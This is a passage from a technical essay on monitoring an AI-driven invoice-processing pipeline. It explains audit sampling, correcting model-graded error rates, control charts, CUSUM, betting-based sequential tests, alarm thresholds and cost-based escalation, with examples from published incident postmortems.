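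Arithmetic can check the document reader's output. The line items and tax should add up to the total, so a misread digit in one of them usually causes a mismatch. If the reader turns "1.250" into €1.25 on an invoice with one line and no tax, the amounts still add up, but they don't match the €1,250 on the purchase order. International bank account numbers contain two check digits that let a program reject any number with a single misread digit, but the program will still accept a fraudster's account because its number is also valid.

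Software can also search the text of the invoice for each value that the reader extracted. A value that appears nowhere in the text is probably made up. This search does not catch the error if the reader extracts the previous balance as the amount due, because both appear on the invoice.

These checks run on every invoice and can stop a payment before it leaves the bank, but someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. They also help locate faults. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring retrieval separately from text generation, because you can't tell from a poor answer alone which of the two caused it. Their only sources on monitoring retrieval quality were vendors' pages, preprints and other grey literature.

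### Known-answer cases

Known-answer cases are invoices for which people have already decided the correct outcome. The company regularly sends them through the live process and diverts the payment instructions to a dummy account. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the results beyond the models' ordinary randomness is a sign that a model, a prompt or an index has changed. This makes the cases especially useful when a supplier may replace a model without notice.

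A test set provides no information about invoices unlike those in it, and it becomes outdated. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe deals with this for an assistant that answers marketers' questions. Every quarter, Adobe draws new cases from real traffic and experts label them. No team may use part of the set during development, so that nobody can tune a component to the final test.

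Daily tests can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of cases at random and the company runs 100 test cases a day, the fault will not appear in the tests on about 45% of days (0.992^100).

### When users noticed before the tests did

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a routing fault that began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

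Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A change to the code that selects the next word exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable word. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, but Anthropic removed it because it believed it had fixed the cause.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also noisy, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company did not start investigating until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately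 connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic began deploying a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

Afterwards, the company developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones and committed to running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate copy of the model could not have found the routing fault, which existed only in the live system.

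OpenAI had a similar experience that autumn with Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), users reported worse results, although staff use and the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The company changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and it ran evaluations on each type of hardware. It found no single large fault that explained the complaints, but it did find smaller problems. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

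In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three changes in its coding product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) limited the length of answers.

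The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The length limit passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version of the product.

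These are the companies' own accounts, but they include unflattering admissions. In all three, complaints from users prompted the investigation. Programmers who use a coding assistant all day notice when it gets worse. The invoice company can't rely on complaints, because a supplier who is paid too much has little reason to complain, so the company has to examine finished invoices itself.

### Grading finished invoices

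A second language model can do some of this work by reading the invoice, the contract and the decision, then marking the decision right or wrong. It can cover every invoice within minutes, and nobody has to prepare correct answers in advance. But if it misses the same kinds of errors as the model that made the decision, it will approve the same wrong payments.

In an audit sample, people check invoices and can find kinds of error that nobody wrote a rule for. Larger samples give more precise estimates of the error rate. If 4.9% of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 200 gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about ±1.3. At five minutes each, 1,000 checks take 83 hours.

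Auditors also need a common way to grade what they find. Adobe uses three severity levels. Severity 0 is an answer that looks right but is wrong, and Adobe aims to keep these below 5%. Severity 1 is an answer that looks wrong and leaves the user stuck. Severity 2 is an answer that looks wrong, but the user can get a correct one by rephrasing the question. Because people disagree about what "looks wrong", Maharaj and colleagues have annotators answer a series of narrower questions, and a decision tree converts their responses into a grade. Experts settle the remaining disagreements. In the invoice process, a payment at last year's rate with a clear explanation would be severity 0, and a needless hold that a clerk can release would be severity 2.

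As traffic grew, Adobe could no longer label every answer, so it tried labelling a sample of interactions whose embeddings, as a group, resembled those of all its traffic. On data it had already labelled, 100 interactions chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 125 random ones, and 450 were as good as 640. A company that copies this method saves staff time but no longer has a simple random sample, so the usual margins of error don't apply without adjustment.

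### Why escalated cases give the wrong error rate

Clerks check only the invoices that the process escalates, so the error rate they find can be much higher than the rate for all invoices. Suppose the process handles 10,000 invoices a day and escalates 500, of which clerks find 150 wrong, or 30%. If 340 of the 9,500 unchecked invoices are also wrong, or 3.6%, the error rate for all invoices is 4.9%.

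The error rate that clerks find among escalated cases is also a poor guide to changes in the overall error rate. If an outdated index adds 1,000 wrong payments a day and the language model is confident about all of them, none reaches a clerk. The clerks still find errors in 30% of the cases they review, while the true error rate rises from 4.9% to 14.9%. The clerks' rate can also fall when the process has not improved. If a cautious manager sends them another 1,000 ordinary invoices, about 36 of those will be wrong, and the error rate among escalated cases falls to about 12%.

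Interventions can also hide whether a prediction was correct. If the fraud scorer blocks a payment, the company may never learn whether the money would have gone to a fraudster.

The company can avoid the selection problem by drawing the audit sample at random from all finished invoices, escalated or not. It can still check a larger share of the escalated invoices if it then weights each group's result by that group's share of all finished invoices. In the example, 5% × 30% + 95% × 3.6% gives the correct 4.9%.

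### Correcting a model's grades with a small audit

A model's grades are plentiful but biased, and auditors' grades are reliable but scarce. Prediction-powered inference combines them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Here θ̂ is the estimated error rate, and m is the number of invoices that both the auditors and the model have graded. Y_j is 1 if the auditor finds invoice j wrong and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ_j is the model's grade on the same scale. The average of Ŷ_j − Y_j over these m invoices is the model's bias, which the estimator subtracts from p̂, the share of the remaining invoices that the model marks as wrong.

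Suppose the company takes 10,000 random invoices from one month. The model grades them all, and auditors check a random 1,000. The model finds 70% of the wrong invoices but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong, so when the true error rate is 4.9%, it reports 8.2% on average. Among the 1,000 audited invoices, the model marks 82 as wrong and the auditors find 49, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the model's 8.2% for all 10,000 invoices gives 4.9%.

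The correction removes the bias, but it can make the estimate less precise than using the auditors' results alone. A tuned version prevents this in large samples by giving the model's grades a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ × (p̂ − p̂_m)

Ȳ is the share of audited invoices that the auditors find wrong, and p̂_m is the share of the same invoices that the model marks as wrong. If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the model, and if λ is 1, it equals the basic version. The company estimates the best λ from the data. Using the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

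| Method | Model finds 70% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of right invoices | Model finds 90% of errors, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 audits alone | ±1.3 | ±1.3 |
| Basic correction | ±1.6 | ±0.9 |
| Tuned correction | ±1.2 | ±0.8 |

The weaker model disagrees with the auditors on 6.2% of invoices, which is more often than invoices are wrong, so its grades mostly add noise. Even after tuning, it adds only as much precision as about 300 extra audits would. The better model makes 1,000 audits as precise as about 2,900. A company should therefore measure how often its grading model raises false flags before paying to grade everything.

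The older Rogan–Gladen method estimates how often the model catches errors and how often it flags correct invoices, then solves for the true error rate. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is less precise than even the basic correction. With the weaker model, the Rogan–Gladen margin would be ±2.4 points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than classical methods when there are very few human labels, and sets a minimum of 15. Fifteen labels are far too few for rare errors. At an error rate of 4.9%, a random sample of 15 invoices would contain no wrong ones almost half the time.

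The audited invoices must also be a random sample of those the model grades. The company cannot use clerks' results from escalated cases for the correction, because the model's bias is likely to differ on difficult invoices. If the supplier updates the grading model, the company needs new audits to measure the updated model's bias.

### Late outcomes

Supplier disputes, reversed payments and recovered duplicates record actual harm. The company already collects many of these records, but it has to link each one to the original decision. If disputes take six weeks to arrive, another 420,000 invoices will have gone through by then. Disputes also reveal underpayments much better than overpayments, so counting them can't replace an audited error rate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the companies that build and use AI systems may be unable to detect incidents whose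 effects are spread thinly, such as an overcharge of a few cents on thousands of invoices.

### Following one invoice through the process

A measurement can show that something is wrong without showing where, and tracing helps locate the fault. Each invoice receives one identifier on arrival, and every component records its work under that identifier and passes the identifier on. The record of a single operation is called a span, and the spans for one invoice form its trace. Every span should identify the exact version of the model, prompt or index used.

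Suppose an auditor finds that the company paid a cleaning firm at last year's rate. The trace shows which contract the retriever returned and that the index was rebuilt on Tuesday night. The company can then list every other invoice that used this index and compare audit results from before and after the rebuild. In August 2025, Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes, while OpenAI's new feedback command provided a similar link between feedback and hardware.

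Tracing across several vendors is easier if their software records the same facts under the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, is developing conventions for generative AI. Recent additions include evaluation results, retrieval steps and whole workflows, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Separate OpenTelemetry conventions cover the steps an agent takes.

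The conventions are unfinished, so names can still change. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release there. One version replaced the field that identifies the model's provider, so a dashboard that searched only for the old name would miss the new records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers of existing tools not to change the version they use by default. This protects old dashboards, but two components may then record the same fact under different names. A company can adopt the conventions now, but it should pin the version and test its dashboards after every upgrade.

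### What the reviews found in practice

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues found mature methods for monitoring drift and model performance but few automated solutions that companies could adapt to their needs. Their 2026 review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent, the servers and the business application. None of its 94 sources covers monitoring of all five, and only eight cover four. A company that wants to follow an invoice from scan to payment will probably have to combine several tools.

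There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are vendors' web pages. The reviewers excluded methods that showed no sign of use by practitioners, so untried academic prototypes can't explain why there are so few live evaluations.

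Software does most of the detection and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation. The most common difficulty, which 31 sources mention, is finding the component that caused a fault. Thirty mention skill gaps or unclear responsibilities, and 15 describe poor alerts or badly set alarm limits, which can lead engineers to ignore alarms.

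## When is a change large enough to raise an alarm?

Suppose the invoice company audits 200 random invoices a day, which keeps about two people busy. At the baseline error rate of 4.9%, they find 9.8 wrong invoices on an average day. Chance alone produces 14 or more errors on about 12% of days, so an alarm set at 14 would send engineers looking for a nonexistent fault every eight or nine days. An alarm set at 25 would almost never go off by chance. But if the true error rate rose to 8%, that alarm would take 56 days on average to go off, and on each of those days the process would get 310 more invoices wrong than usual.

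Moving the limit only trades false alarms against delay in detecting real changes. To reduce both, the company needs more data or a method that makes better use of the data it has.

### The population stability index

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure of input drift is the population stability index. The company sorts invoices into bins, for example by currency or amount, and compares each bin's share now (a) with its share in a reference period (e):

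PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes these limits as rules of thumb that are hard to justify statistically.

They can miss a large change. If foreign-currency invoices double from 10% to 20% of the total, the index is

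(0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.08

By the usual rule, the mix of invoices counts as stable, even though the process now receives 1,000 more foreign-currency invoices a day. The share of foreign-currency invoices would have to pass 21% to reach the lower limit and 29% to reach the upper one.

The index is 0.08 whatever the error rates are, but the harm depends on how much the error rate differs between foreign-currency invoices and the others. If the process gets 20% of foreign-currency invoices wrong and 3.2% of the others, doubling the foreign-currency share from 10% to 20% raises the overall error rate from 4.9% to 6.6%. If the error rate is the same for both groups, the overall rate doesn't change.

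The limits are also the same for every sample size. With ten equal bins and only 100 invoices, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 about one time in three. With 10,000 invoices, chance contributes only about 0.001, so a real change can be far larger than chance would produce and still leave the index below 0.1. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty.

A significance test takes sample size into account, but with large samples it can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about the change. They also describe a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any bin, with a limit that the company sets lower where an inaccurate model could cost more. The doubling of foreign-currency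 invoices is a 100% change on this measure, so any sensible limit would catch it, but the same limit would also catch a rise from ten invoices a day to 20 in a tiny bin.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, measured drift and accuracy on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector that used the images and the model's outputs picked up the change after some delay. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The model's average AUROC over many conditions stayed about the same, but its scores for single conditions changed more.

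The detector's sensitivity varied in ways that would be hard to predict. With 4,000 images per sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it didn't detect even a large increase in male patients.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation of two X-ray models (the numbers a model computes before its final answer) in directions that the final layer does not use, so the outputs did not change. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for instance by blurring them, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Signals from the outputs also better predicted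 how much accuracy fell. Neither model met the researchers' preset quality standard, so the percentages are weak evidence about hospital use, but the six tests show that an alarm can be statistically correct and still irrelevant to the result.

The opposite case is more dangerous for the invoice company. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the relation between inputs and correct answers in data from a medical-expenditure survey. The reading from a monitor that used only the inputs stayed low, while a monitor that also used the correct answers raised an alarm. The renegotiated delivery charges described earlier would have the same effect.

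Input drift generally correlates only weakly with lost accuracy, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, though the two sometimes occur together. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detector that got worse as its inputs shifted, with no detectable change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Kore and colleagues suggest a more modest use of drift alarms, as a prompt to check the model's accuracy again. For the invoice company, a jump in foreign-currency invoices would be a reason to audit more of them that week, and the company would use the results to decide whether to stop payments.

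### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit based on its normal variation. For n audited invoices and a baseline error rate p, the customary three-sigma limit is

np + 3 × √(np(1 − p))

With n at 200 and p at 4.9%, this gives 9.8 + 3 × 3.05, or just under 19, so 19 or more errors in a day raise an alarm. If the error rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs on 0.47% of days, or about once every 212 days. If the true error rate rises to 8%, the audit finds an average of 16 errors a day and reaches 19 on about one day in four. The mean delay before an alarm is therefore four days, during which the process makes about 1,240 extra errors. About one time in 18, there is no alarm within ten days.

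A two-sigma limit, at 16 errors, would cut the mean delay to just under two days but give a false alarm every 26 days. Auditing 1,000 invoices a day with a three-sigma limit would cut the delay to about 1.1 days but take five times as much staff time.

These figures depend on the baseline. If the company estimated 4.9% from a sample of 1,000 invoices, the true rate could easily be 5.9%, and a limit of 19 would then give a false alarm every 35 days. The formula also assumes that the true rate is the same every day. If it normally varies between 3.9% on some days and 5.9% on others, false alarms occur about every 70 days. Such variation is likely in practice. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that successive outputs of a deployed language model depend on earlier ones through users' reactions, retrieved documents and tools, so formulas that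 assume independence may not hold.

Recalculating the limit from recent data reduces false alarms when the baseline moves for harmless reasons. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of language-model agents that kept learning from one another. Limits fixed at the start produced repeated false alarms as the group evolved, while limits based on the last 200 steps mostly avoided them. However, recalculated limits can also adjust to a slow decline in performance. If the invoice error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, a 30-day average stays within about 0.2 points of it, so the rate could reach 8% after seven months without ever looking unusual. The company can guard against this by keeping a second, fixed limit that only a named person may change.

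### Adding up small excesses

A control chart uses only the current day's count. Three days in a row with 15, 16 and 15 errors are strong evidence of a problem, but none of them reaches 19. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors on day t, and k is a reference value roughly halfway between the normal count and the count the company wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a good month does not offset a later bad week. An alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit h.

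For the invoice process, k can be 13, which is between 9.8 and 16. With h at 7, false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart. Over the three days above, the sum rises to 2, 5 and then 7, so it reaches h and sets off the alarm on the third day. The table shows the average number of days until an alarm, assuming the sum is zero when the change begins.

| True error rate | Control chart (limit 19) | CUSUM (k = 13, h = 7) |
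|---|---|---|
| 4.9%, no change | 212 | 222 |
| 6.5% | 16 | 9 |
| 8% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 14.9%, as with the outdated index | 1.0 | 1.0 |

CUSUM helps most with small changes and doesn't help with large ones, which either method catches the next day. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also recommends it for small, gradual shifts, where methods that compare one time window with another tend to do worse. A company that already runs a daily audit can add a CUSUM in a spreadsheet.

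### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test controls the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. If a dashboard repeats the test after every new result, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated data in which nothing changed. A standard test with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked repeatedly as data arrived. Dividing the 10% among all the checks kept the overall error rate within 10% but made the test much less sensitive.

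A test martingale avoids the problem by treating evidence as the winnings of a gambler. The gambler starts with €1 and bets every day that the invoice error rate is above 4.9%. The bets are fair or worse if the rate is 4.9% or lower, so in that case the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets out the general form, in which wealth is a product of daily factors:

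M_t = e_1 × e_2 × … × e_t

Each factor is zero or more and, given everything seen so far, has an expected value of at most 1 if nothing is wrong. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of ever becoming rich by luck:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches €20. The chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

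To detect a rise to 8%, a suitable factor for a day with x errors among 200 invoices is

(0.08 / 0.049)^x × (0.92 / 0.951)^(200 − x)

A day with 16 errors multiplies the wealth by 5.7, and a day with 10 errors cuts it to a quarter. Two days with 16 errors each would turn €1 into about €33 and raise the alarm.

That speed depends on starting at the right moment. After 30 ordinary days the gambler has almost nothing left, and it would then take about four weeks at 8% to reach €20. CUSUM in effect solves this by topping the gambler's wealth up to €1 whenever it falls lower. With k at 12.7, the CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of that wealth on a different scale. The top-ups invalidate Ville's guarantee, since a gambler who always gets more money will eventually win by luck. CUSUM can still limit how often false alarms occur, and this limit is usually stated as the average time until the first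 one.

### From any change to a harmful one

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond only to changes that do harm. Their test compares the error rate after launch with the rate before it, plus a tolerance that the company chooses. It computes an upper bound U on the old error rate and a lower bound L_t on the new one, and it raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times at once, so constant checking does not add false alarms. In one experiment, a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on images distorted in several ways, and the alarm had a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways caused an alarm consistently, although it looked like the mildest distortion to a person. In another experiment, which tolerated a five-point loss, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused an alarm.

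The method makes few assumptions. The loss per case must have an upper limit. Scoring each case as right or wrong meets this requirement, but measuring loss in money does so only if the company caps the amount. Cases must be independent, though the error rate may change over time. The method also needs correct answers for at least some cases, which the audit sample can supply, and these answers may arrive late.

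When the error rate drifts, the test measures its average since monitoring began, so it responds slowly to a recent change. If the invoice process runs at 4.9% for 100 days and then jumps to 8%, that average takes 48 days to rise by one percentage point. To detect changes sooner, the company can start a new test every day and react to the first alarm from any of them, but this brings back occasional false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first one is only guaranteed to be at least 20 days. Guaranteeing at least 200 days requires lowering that chance to 0.5%.

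Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild changes instead of only tolerating them. It measures how unusual the model's error on each new case is compared with past errors, and uses a martingale, a running measure of evidence, to detect whether unusual errors have become more or less common than expected. When a parallel monitor detects a change in the inputs, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. In the medical-expenditure data, a harmless change in the mix of patients set off the standard martingale but not the weighted one.

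When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect it, depending on the dataset, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. The two methods partly test for different things, because WATCH reacts to any such change and the older method has to establish that errors have increased. The gap mostly closed when both used versions that restart. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, and the older method took 111, 154 and 193.

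WATCH also needs a correct answer for every case it uses. Its guarantee assumes that each new case can depend on which cases came before it but not on their order, an assumption that early versions of the paper left out. Invoices may violate this assumption even on a normal day, because suppliers send them in batches and errors come in runs.

If fraud attempts double in December, the fraud scorer will miss more of them even if it works as well as ever. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) addresses this problem for credit models by taking the month's number of defaults as given and testing only whether they fall on the loans the model rated as risky. A similar monitor for the fraud scorer would not raise an alarm over the December rise, but would if confirmed frauds began to turn up among invoices with low scores.

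### When the grader changes

Auditing is slow, so companies that use language models often monitor quality with a second model's grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the kind of correction that prediction-powered inference applies to a model's grades. At each step, the combined monitor received one question with a human-approved answer and 15 that only a model had answered. The researchers began giving a small language model harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human answers. With the best grading model, the combined monitor raised the alarm at step 450, which was still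 170 steps after the error rate passed the permitted level.

A drop in the grades can also mean that the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of human-graded cases, which the grading model grades repeatedly alongside its normal work. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the model's grades on them must come from the grader. If only the grades on new work fall, the product has probably become worse. The invoice company could use its known-answer cases for this.

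Li tested the idea on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, in runs of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. When a stricter prompt made the grader harsher on the chatbot answers, the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. Those runs used 200 fixed cases, with one marked after every five new items. In a test with a simulated change of grader, using 50 fixed cases and marking them a quarter as often was too slow, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

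In the same experiments, repeating a significance test on a moving window at every new result, as dashboards commonly do, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing changed. A betting test did so in 3% of those runs, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, in 8%. But Page–Hinkley detected a real switch to a slightly more lenient grading model in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the betting test. CUSUM may still suit the invoice audit, because the company knows the size of the change it wants to detect and can set k to match.

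An overall average can completely hide a fault that affects only one category. When quality fell in only one of six topics, a monitor on the overall average never detected the decline, whatever share of answers the stronger model graded. In the chatbot data, separate monitors for each topic detected 43 of 60 such declines and missed 17. A monitor on the overall average would probably also miss errors that a document reader starts to make on invoices from one small country, so the company has good reason to run separate monitors for countries, currencies and large suppliers.

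### Forty monitors at once

Suppose the company ends up with 40 monitors, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

That makes about 12 false alarms a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, engineers will waste their time on more than nine out of ten alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of monitors. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% a day limits each of the 40 monitors to 0.025%. On the control chart for the daily audit, this raises the limit from 18 errors to 23. The mean delay in detecting a rise in the error rate to 8% then increases from three days to about 20.

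A method that accumulates evidence can be made equally strict with much less added delay. If the company doubles the CUSUM limit from 7 to 14, false alarms become roughly 50 times rarer, while the mean delay grows only from three days to a little over five. For a betting test, the company multiplies the required wealth by the number of monitors. Li does this for 30 combinations of topic and quality measure, which raises the threshold from 10 to 300. If wealth grows 5.7-fold a day, reaching the higher threshold would take about two more days.

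The company could also divide the permitted rate unequally, giving half of the 1% to the audit, which measures actual errors, and sharing the rest among the other 39 monitors. The control chart for the audit would then keep its limit of 19 and its delay of four days.

Another common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the expected share of alarms that are false. It is as strict as Bonferroni when only one monitor shows a change but more lenient when many do, so it suits faults that affect several measurements. It needs a p-value from every monitor, and hard rules such as "the contract must cover the invoice date" don't provide one.

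In practice, monitors are seldom independent. An index rebuilt with the wrong settings on Tuesday night could lower the average retrieval similarity, raise the share of invoices on hold, break the rule on contract dates and make known-answer cases fail, all by Wednesday noon. The four alarms might go to four people, each of whom sees a small problem. To group alarms by shared cause, the software collects those that occur close together and looks up in the traces which model version, index or supplier the affected invoices have in common. One person then receives a single message that lists all four measurements and the new index.

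Grouping alarms can hide a real fault in a group that looks familiar. If every month-end produces a cluster of alarms about volume and response time, an engineer may dismiss the whole cluster on the day it also contains a jump in wrong bank accounts. A safer rule is that grouping may reduce the number of messages but must never lower the priority of the most serious alarm in the group.

### Limits set by expected loss

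Three sigma is a conventional threshold, and no mathematical rule makes it the right one for invoices. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues note that acceptable limits depend on a system's goals and context, and that people can tell whether a detectable change matters only by looking at the business process that uses the model's output. A company can apply this by estimating what false alarms and delays cost.

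Suppose an extra wrong invoice costs €20 on average, so each day at 8% costs €6,200. Suppose also that such a drift happens twice a year, that staff fix it as soon as the alarm goes off, and that a false alarm costs €2,000 in wasted investigation. With 200 audits a day, the control chart's yearly costs are roughly as follows.

| Limit (errors a day) | False alarms a year | Mean delay in days | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
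|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.9 | 1.9 | €27,800 | €23,100 | €50,900 |
| 17 | 7.3 | 2.3 | €14,600 | €28,600 | €43,200 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 3.0 | €7,300 | €36,800 | €44,100 |
| 19 | 1.7 | 4.0 | €3,400 | €49,500 | €52,900 |
| 23 | 0.05 | 20 | €100 | €245,000 | €245,000 |

The cheapest limit is 17, below the three-sigma limit of 19. If every alarm stopped all payments and a false one cost €10,000, the cheapest limit would be 19. The best limit therefore depends on the response to an alarm. A cheap response, such as auditing another 200 invoices the same afternoon, justifies a low limit, while an expensive one needs stronger evidence. The company can use a low limit to trigger more checks and a higher one to stop payments.

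The inputs to this calculation are guesses, especially the number of drifts a year, but the result is not very sensitive to them near the minimum. Limits of 17 and 18 cost almost the same. A limit of 23, which the Bonferroni correction would require, costs more than five times as much.

An average of €20 per error is a poor guide to rare, large losses. A daily count would record a €400,000 payment to a fraudster as one error. A single payment above a certain amount should raise an alarm if the bank account does not match the supplier's file.

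## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

A review costs money, and the reviewer will sometimes be wrong too. Case escalation therefore pays only when the expected loss from an automatic error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's own error:

p × L > c + r × L

Here p is the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is, c is the cost of a review and r is the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Suppose a wrong payment loses €400, a review costs €3 and reviewers err on 1% of cases. Dividing by L gives

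p > 3 / 400 + 0.01 = 0.0175

The company should escalate any payment with more than a 1.75% chance of being wrong.

The limit depends heavily on how much an error costs. Most errors in the invoice process are needless holds, which cost almost nothing. If one error in 20 is instead a wrong payment that loses €400, the average error costs €20, the figure used to set the alarm limits in the previous section. At €20, the limit rises to 16%.

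The limit can never fall below the reviewer's error rate, no matter how large the loss is. If the process is wrong on 0.5% of a group of invoices and clerks are wrong on 1%, sending that group to the clerks adds errors.

### What a detector sends to review

The company doesn't know p for an individual invoice, so it needs a way to estimate it. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the wrong invoices and 10% of the correct ones. Each day it flags 392 of the 490 wrong invoices and 951 of the 9,510 correct ones. Clerks review these 1,343 invoices, 29% of which are wrong, at a cost of about €4,000 a day. The other 8,657 invoices go through automatically, and 98 of them, or 1.1%, are wrong.

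Both groups' error rates are on the correct side of the 1.75% limit. A more sensitive detector setting might still be worth its cost. That depends on the error rate among the additional invoices it would flag, rather than the average error rate among those already flagged.

| Detector setting | Invoices reviewed a day | Share of them wrong | Invoices added by this setting | Share of the added invoices wrong |
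|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of wrong, 10% of correct | 1,343 | 29% | 1,343 | 29% |
| Flags 90% of wrong, 30% of correct | 3,294 | 13% | 1,951 | 2.5% |
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 4.9% | 6,706 | 0.7% |

If each error loses €400, the middle setting is worth using, because 2.5% is above 1.75%. If each error loses €20, the company should stop at 1,343 reviews. Reviewing every invoice is a mistake in both cases. If clerks get 1% of their reviews wrong, it would leave 100 wrong invoices a day, while the middle setting would leave about 82 (49 that the detector misses and 33 that the clerks get wrong). This result depends on the assumed 1% error rate, which the next section examines.

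### Fixed triggers

The simplest way to choose cases is a fixed trigger, a rule that escalates every invoice with a specific visible feature. Common triggers are a large amount, a payment the company can't reverse, and a new supplier or bank account.

The cost rule can set the amount. If the company knows only that 4.9% of invoices are wrong, review pays whenever

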